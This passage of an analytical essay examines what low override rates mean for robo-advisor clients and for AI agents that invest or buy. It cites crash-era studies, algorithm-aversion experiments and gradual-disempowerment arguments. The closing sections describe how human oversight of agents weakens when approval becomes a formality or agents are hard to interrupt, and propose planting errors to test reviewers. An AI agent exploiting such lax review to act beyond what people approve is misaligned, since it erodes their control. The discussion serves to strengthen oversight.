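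Even that may not be an effect of switching. Defaults lower a lender's return and, according to the same paper, lead her to change her use of the robot. An unlucky lender would therefore switch more and earn less even if switching did no harm. The researchers compared the lenders who varied their use most with similar ones who varied it least, and still found lower returns. But they matched people on age, experience and types of loans, none of which measures luck, and the closest matches left only 59 lenders. A better test would compare the loans a lender picked while the robot was off with the ones it would have picked for her, but the researchers had no record of its recommendations.

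### A robot that cut risk in the 2020 crash

Liu, Yang and Wen (2023), in *Judge me on my losers*, studied the crash using daily records from an online investment platform where clients could manage their own money, use a robo-advisor, or do both. They matched robo-advisor users with non-users who had similar characteristics and portfolios before the crash, then compared their returns after it began.

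Robot users lost significantly less. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024) reports that the platform was in Taiwan and that the study covered four weeks on either side of February 24, 2020. With an average portfolio of $43,208, a robot user would have lost $1,599 less than a non-user, or 3.7% of the portfolio. The article also describes a "daily performance advantage of nearly 13%," which may be a relative difference in daily returns. It can't be 13% of the portfolio, because that would be more than $5,600 in a single day.

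The users' advantage came from the assets the robot managed, not the ones they managed themselves. This makes it less likely that they did better simply because better investors choose a robot.

According to Liu and colleagues, the investors without robots lost more partly because they kept the same level of risk while the robot moved into less risky funds. In the Minnesota Star Tribune, Yang recommends robots to amateurs who are likely to panic when markets fall. But the investors without robots in his study didn't rush to sell, and some panic selling would have helped them over those four weeks.

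This robot also did the opposite of a standard robo-advisor, which buys stocks after they fall. A Betterment client who paused rebalancing in late February would have avoided buying into a falling market, so in the short run her override would have moved her portfolio in the same direction as the Taiwanese robot. The result is evidence for cutting risk early in this crash, but it provides little evidence about whether investors should avoid overriding robo-advisors.

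The timing also makes the strategy look better, because the four weeks from February 24 ended almost exactly when US stocks reached their low. The same problem affects the result for 401(k) savers who had made changes and were ahead at the end of March. The newspaper reports that robot users kept their advantage when markets began to recover, but it isn't clear whether they earned more during the recovery or just kept their earlier lead. In normal markets, the two groups earned about the same.

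Liu and colleagues compare people who used the robot with people who didn't, so they have no estimate for clients who used it and then overruled it. Such a client might have lost more by stopping the robot from selling risky funds in February. She might also have gained from a recovery that the robot would have kept her out of.

### When a lower return is worth it

An override can lower a client's expected return and still be the right decision. The client in the earlier rebalancing example had $8,200 left after stocks fell by 30%. Suppose she has to pay $7,500 in tuition next month, which the questionnaire didn't cover. If she leaves the algorithm alone and stocks fall another 20%, she will have $7,216 and be short. If she cuts her target to 40% stocks, she will have $7,544 and can pay. If stocks recover instead, the override will have cost her about $700. She accepts that possible cost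 to be sure she can pay the tuition, but in a study that compares only returns, the override would then look like a mistake.

If a client's answers overstated her tolerance for risk and the algorithm set her risk level too high, her override should be judged by whether the new portfolio suits her better, which it may do even if she earns less. Researchers could ask her about risk again some months later, without showing her the old answers. If her new answers match the level she moved to, she was probably correcting the algorithm. If she lowered her risk after a crash and raised it again once prices had recovered, she more likely acted out of fear.

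Some overrides are errors regardless of what the client wants. Lambrecht and colleagues compare asset D to a managed fund that charges more than an ETF that tracks the same index. A client who insists on such a fund pays more for the same investments. Researchers can count these errors without knowing anything about the client's finances. But most overrides in the field data are changes of risk level, withdrawals and departures, none of which is an obvious error.

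Researchers could adapt the ten-week market to test whether people override for good reasons. Cash falls by 10% a week, so £50 held entirely in cash will be worth £17.43 at the end. Researchers could privately tell half of the participants that they will get a bonus only if they finish with at least £17, and leave the bonus out of the robot's calculations. Holding only cash would guarantee those participants the bonus, while the robot's portfolio could fall below £17 after a few bad draws. If they overrode the robot much more often than the others did, they would be using their control to act on information the robot lacked.

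## What a low override rate says about control

A client who will soon need $7,500 for tuition has a good reason to override her robo-advisor, but she may not do it because she hasn't looked at her account in months. In the provider's records, she looks the same as a client who checked the portfolio last week and was happy with it. Both count toward a low override rate, though only the client who checked has used her control.

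### Six explanations for the same rate

Clients may leave an algorithm alone because they are satisfied, because they aren't paying attention, or because they mean to change something and keep putting it off. They may also find it too hard to make changes, let the provider talk them out of it, or not know that they can change anything. Researchers could test these explanations because each predicts something different.

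| Explanation | What records or surveys should show | What should happen in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Clients look at the portfolio, keep it, and know roughly how much they hold in stocks | Reminders and easier steps barely raise overrides |
| Inattention | Few clients visit or know their risk level | Reminders bring visits, and some of the visitors override |
| Inertia | Clients say they plan a change but haven't made it months later | Requiring everyone to choose raises overrides |
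| Difficulty of acting | Clients start requests and abandon them | Removing steps raises overrides without any reminder |
| Reassurance by the provider | Clients drop requests after a call or warning screen | Clients who randomly get no warning override more |
| Ignorance of the right to act | Clients answer wrongly when asked what they can change | Telling them raises overrides |

A low override rate could well mean that investors are satisfied because they prefer the algorithm's judgment. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

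A single test rarely isolates one explanation. A reminder can prompt both a client who forgot her account and one who was putting off a change, so researchers should also check what each client did before the reminder. If a client visited her account twice in the month before it without acting, inertia is more likely than inattention.

Records of which pages clients open can also help explain a low override rate. *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision Making*, a conference paper, uses records of every asset page that more than 13,000 investors viewed on a Chinese platform. The investors looked at only a few of the available funds, but chose much better among those few than standard analyses suggest. A robo-advisor could similarly record whether a client who kept her risk level had first opened the page of alternatives.

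Investors who have trouble trading can easily be mistaken for calm ones. When stocks fell in early February 2018, Vanguard said that 97% of its households hadn't traded over six days. A reader quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vanguard* (2018) complained that the website had been down during the most volatile hours, and compared the company to "an employer locking his workers in the factory" and boasting of no turnover. Most of those households probably wouldn't have traded anyway, since so few do in a normal week, but we can't tell from the 97% figure how many tried to.

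### Two services with a 1% override rate

Suppose two services have 1,000 clients each, and ten clients at each override the algorithm during a year. At Service A, 80% of clients review their portfolio and keep it. At Service B, only 5% look at theirs. Assume nobody overrides without looking first.

The services then send a randomly chosen half of their clients a plain message showing their current portfolio. The table scales the invented results to 1,000 clients.

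| Per 1,000 clients | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode, no reminder | 10 | 10 |
| Looked, no reminder | 810 | 50 |
| Override rate among those who looked | 1.2% | 20% |
| Looked, with reminder | 900 | 450 |
| Overrode, with reminder | 11 | 50 |

The override rate among those who looked already separates the services, but the 20% at Service B is misleading. Clients who look without a prompt may do so because they already want a change. The reminder gives a better estimate for everyone else:

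effect of looking = (override rate with reminder − rate without) ÷ (share who looked with reminder − share without)

At Service B, the share of clients who changed something after the reminder got them to look is (5% − 1%) ÷ (45% − 5%), or 10%. At Service A it is about 1%. If the 950 Service B clients who didn't look would respond like those the reminder got to look, about 95 of them would change something after looking, and the override rate would be about 10.5% instead of 1%. This estimate assumes that the reminder affects overrides only by getting people to look, so it would be wrong if the message itself alarmed them.

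Even at Service B, nine out of ten of the extra visitors kept the portfolio. Inattentive clients can still have a portfolio they would approve of. But they would be just as unlikely to object if the algorithm made a mistake, so their agreement after the fact doesn't show that they retain control.

### Visits and real review

Service A's 80% would be less impressive if "reviewing" only meant logging in. *Attention Utility* (Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2024) finds that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their stocks. *The Ostrich in Us*, a working paper on bank and other personal accounts, finds that people also log in because income has arrived. Neither kind of visit requires a client to judge what an algorithm has done.

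Clients also tend to log in less when oversight might matter most. *Financial Attention*, by Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports that account logins drop by 9.5% after market declines and that investors pay less attention when expected volatility is high. Columbia Business School's summary of the research says that investors who stop looking are less likely to trade after a downturn, which may spare them mistakes. Good returns therefore can't show that clients were exercising control, because looking away could have produced the same returns.

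The 2020 crash seems to have been different. WealthBriefing reports that Vanguard's daily web traffic was 10% higher from February 20 to the end of March than in the seven weeks before. This may be partly because attention rises when the news covers the stock market, according to Columbia Business School's summary. Total traffic can also rise while many clients stay away, if the rest visit several times a day.

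A more direct test is to see whether clients catch a mistake. In the context of AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes showing reviewers proposals that contain a material error, with a safeguard that stops the action before it can do harm. A robo-advisor could do the same with clients who had agreed to take part. For example, a client saving for a house next year might get notice of a move to 90% stocks, and researchers would count how many clients objected before the trade date. This would test whether clients notice the error, judge it and act in time, which a count of logins doesn't measure.

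### What a rise in a crash could mean

If clients override more often in a crash, they may be watching closely and using their control when it matters, or they may be acting from fear, when their judgment is at its worst. If overrides don't rise, clients may be calm or may have stopped looking.

The direction of trades helps a little. Vanguard's figures cover all its investors, most of whom weren't using a robo-advisor, but they suggest that few fled stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2020) reports that about 8% of Vanguard's US households traded between February 19 and March 20, 2020, and about seven in ten of those moved money into stocks. According to Vanguard's *Cash panickers*, less than 0.5% of its investors abandoned stocks for cash between February 19 and May 31. WealthBriefing reports that more than 80% of those who did would have done better by the end of May if they had kept their stocks.

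That last figure doesn't prove they were wrong to sell. Nobody knew in March that stocks would recover so fast, and a lower return can be worth accepting, as in the tuition example. Buying doesn't prove good judgment either.

A client's beliefs before she acted are better evidence. Utkus and his coauthors surveyed Vanguard investors about economic growth and stock returns before, during and after the March 2020 crash, and linked the answers to their trades. If robo-advisor clients who lowered their risk had also lowered their long-term expectations, or had lost income, that would suggest they acted on judgment. If their expectations and finances hadn't changed, and their requests clustered on the days of the steepest falls, fear would be the better explanation.

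Providers could also carry out each request immediately and ask the client a few days later whether to keep or reverse it. They would need to require an answer, because a client who ignored the question might be keeping the change out of inertia. If most clients chose to keep their changes while prices were still low, momentary panic would be a less likely explanation for the requests, though a fear that lasted for weeks would still be possible.

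### How often the algorithm should ask

A robo-advisor that contacts its clients more often learns sooner about changes in their lives, but it also picks up more of their momentary fears. Capponi and colleagues model this trade-off. In their model, a client reports

reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × average surprise)

The surprise is the market's monthly return minus its expected return, averaged over the months since the last contact. β measures how strongly recent returns influence the investor.

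The client from the first section has a risk aversion of γ = 2 and holds 60% in stocks under the simple formula there. Suppose β is 4, a value that Capponi and colleagues use in an illustration, and stocks return 10 percentage points less than expected this month after performing as expected in earlier months. If the robo-advisor asks about risk every month, she reports a risk aversion of 2 × e^0.4, or about 3, and her share of stocks falls to 40%. If it asks every three months, the shortfall averages 3.3 points a month and her share falls to about 52%. If it asks once a year, her share falls to 58%.

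Yearly contact removes most of the fear, but the algorithm might not learn for months that she has lost her job. Capponi and colleagues measure the overall error as the average percentage gap between the client's true risk tolerance (1 ÷ γ) and the algorithm's estimate. Their approximation is

error ≈ 0.8 × [(1 − q) × βσ/√φ + q × √(β²σ²/φ + s²)]

Here φ is the number of months between contacts, σ is the stock market's monthly volatility, and s is the typical size of a personal change. q is roughly the chance that her circumstances have changed since the last contact. It equals p × (φ − 1)/2, where p is the chance of a change in any month. Longer gaps shrink the part of the error that comes from fear, because φ is in the denominator, but they raise q.

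With β = 4 and the paper's other illustrative values (20% annual volatility, p = 5% and s = 0.64), the error is about 18% with monthly contact, 12% with contact every four months, and 18% with yearly contact. The best gap between contacts is longer when recent returns sway the client more or markets are more volatile, and shorter when the client's circumstances change often.

In a crash, volatility rises, which favors a longer gap between contacts, but more people lose their jobs, which favors a shorter one. The model can't show which effect was larger in March 2020, because it assumes that changes in clients' personal circumstances are unrelated to the market. It also treats every response to recent returns as bias, so a client who learns from a loss that she can't tolerate much risk is counted as making an error.

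Capponi and colleagues point out that clients who get in touch after extreme returns bring more bias than clients contacted on a fixed schedule. Their 2020 slides list restricting interaction during bad economic conditions as a possible future development, to keep clients in the stock market. In their simulations, a client who cuts stocks from 60% to 42% in every recession earns an average of 5.3% a year over ten years, while one who keeps 60% earns 6.1%.

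But a provider can send fewer questions without stopping clients from changing their risk level. Blocking changes in a downturn would also prevent clients who had lost income from adjusting their risk, and the block would then explain the low override rate. A provider could instead ask about facts during a downturn, such as a lost job or an upcoming bill, and ask about feelings when markets are calmer.

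### How little control people need to accept an algorithm

Taking away all control might also make people less willing to use an algorithm. In an experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a math test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

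A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust a model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to ten, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Those who chose the model with a limit of two percentiles didn't use all the control they had, and moved its forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles.

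The option to adjust also made forecasts more accurate, because more people used the model. In a third experiment, people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. These findings fit the view in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) that people resist algorithms partly because they want agency.

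Predicting strangers' test scores for a few dollars is very different from managing one's savings. But if the results carry over, a robo-advisor could keep clients happy by letting them exclude a fund or two, even if this barely changed their risk. Clients' satisfaction would then be poor evidence of how much control they had.

The first experiment also suggests that agreement with a model shouldn't be treated as independent judgment. People who saw the model's forecast and could change it freely ended up about 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with about 19 for people who made their own forecasts without seeing it. Seeing the model's answer probably drew people toward it. A robo-advisor could check for this by asking a random half of new clients to choose a portfolio before showing them the recommendation.

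### Keeping the right to decide while losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about a much larger loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work and judgment. If AI replaces that work and judgment, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and votes and purchases have less influence too. Elections and oversight boards could survive while AI systems made most of the real decisions. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because companies and governments that keep close human oversight may lose out to competitors that don't.

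A robo-advisor's client can keep every legal right over her account and still have no practical influence because she never looks at it. If most clients are like her, the provider can raise fees or choose worse funds with less risk of losing clients. Attentive clients may protect the others, because a provider that charges everyone the same fee has to keep the attentive ones from leaving. That protection weakens if the provider can identify the attentive clients and offer only them a better deal.

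One reply is that delegation is itself a choice. A client who hires a robo-advisor has decided to spend her time on something else, and monitoring every trade would defeat the purpose. She still sets the goal, owns the money and can leave. By this argument, we should expect a low override rate when delegation succeeds.

The reply is convincing for someone who understood the service, had reasonable alternatives and could still notice if it stopped serving her. It is much weaker for workers whose employers enrolled them by default, and for the French clients who misunderstood who would make decisions. A choice made at 35 may also mean less at 60 if the client has forgotten how to judge a portfolio. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in which people stop developing skills they expect machines to take over.

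Kulveit and colleagues could also accept that each person chose freely and still object to the overall result. One company that lets an AI choose its suppliers may save money, but if all companies do so, people may lose influence over the economy without anyone having chosen it. Data on individual clients can't show whether that would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that robo-advisor data can't test either.

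Robo-advisors are weak evidence for the broader theory because they mostly hold ordinary funds and follow fairly simple rules, and people still earn and spend the money. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and suggest tracking "the scale of unsupervised AI spending." A low override rate would be a poor substitute for that measure, because Services A and B have the same rate but very different amounts of supervision.

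### From rebalancing rules to AI agents

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret for AI agents that choose investments or buy things, but these agents can do far more than a typical robo-advisor. A client with a 60% stock target knows roughly what the algorithm will do after a crash. An agent that is free to choose investments might put all her money into one company, so leaving it alone means accepting a much wider range of outcomes. The finding that French savers lost little by ignoring alerts doesn't apply to such an agent, because those savers had diversified portfolios that were only slightly off target.

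*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always ask before taking irreversible actions, including purchases, but most robo-advisors buy and sell without asking. Skipping approval is easier to defend for rebalancing than for shopping, since the client can usually reverse a trade at some cost in taxes and price changes, while a shopper may be unable to return what an agent has bought.

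Asking for approval every time also has drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each step as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and recommends deciding when to ask based on an action's risk and reversibility. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less carefully when requests are too frequent or rushed. This trade-off resembles the one in Capponi and colleagues' model, but the cause is fatigue instead of fear, so waiting for a calmer market wouldn't help.

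Measured override rates for agents that invest or spend money are hard to find, and a low rate would be difficult to interpret without knowing how carefully people review. If reviewers reject only bad proposals, then

rejection rate = share of proposals that are bad × share of bad proposals the reviewer catches

A 1% rejection rate could mean that 1% of proposals are bad and the reviewer catches them all, or that 10% are bad and she catches one in ten. Planting known errors among the proposals can show which is true. If she catches only two out of 20 planted errors, the agent is probably making many mistakes that she misses, provided that the planted errors are about as easy to spot as real ones.

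*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how well they review a sample of cases. It argues that when approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the official policy allows. The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. If developers counted a low rejection rate as proof of reliability, they would also relax the requirements for agents whose reviewers were careless.

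Many AI agents don't yet give users good ways to watch or interrupt them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five that users couldn't easily steer mid-task. Only five had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twelve had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit. A low override rate for an agent that is hard to watch or interrupt could come from its design as easily as from users' trust.

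Evidence from robo-advisors probably applies best to agents with narrow limits, such as one that can reorder household supplies for up to $100 a month from approved shops. Its owner knows roughly what it will do, a mistake costs little, and the purchases go through by default. Defaults, reminders and extra steps are likely to have similar effects, although override rates may differ. If she raises the limit to $10,000 and lets the agent choose any seller, her years of leaving smaller purchases alone are weak evidence of whether she would catch a bad one in time.
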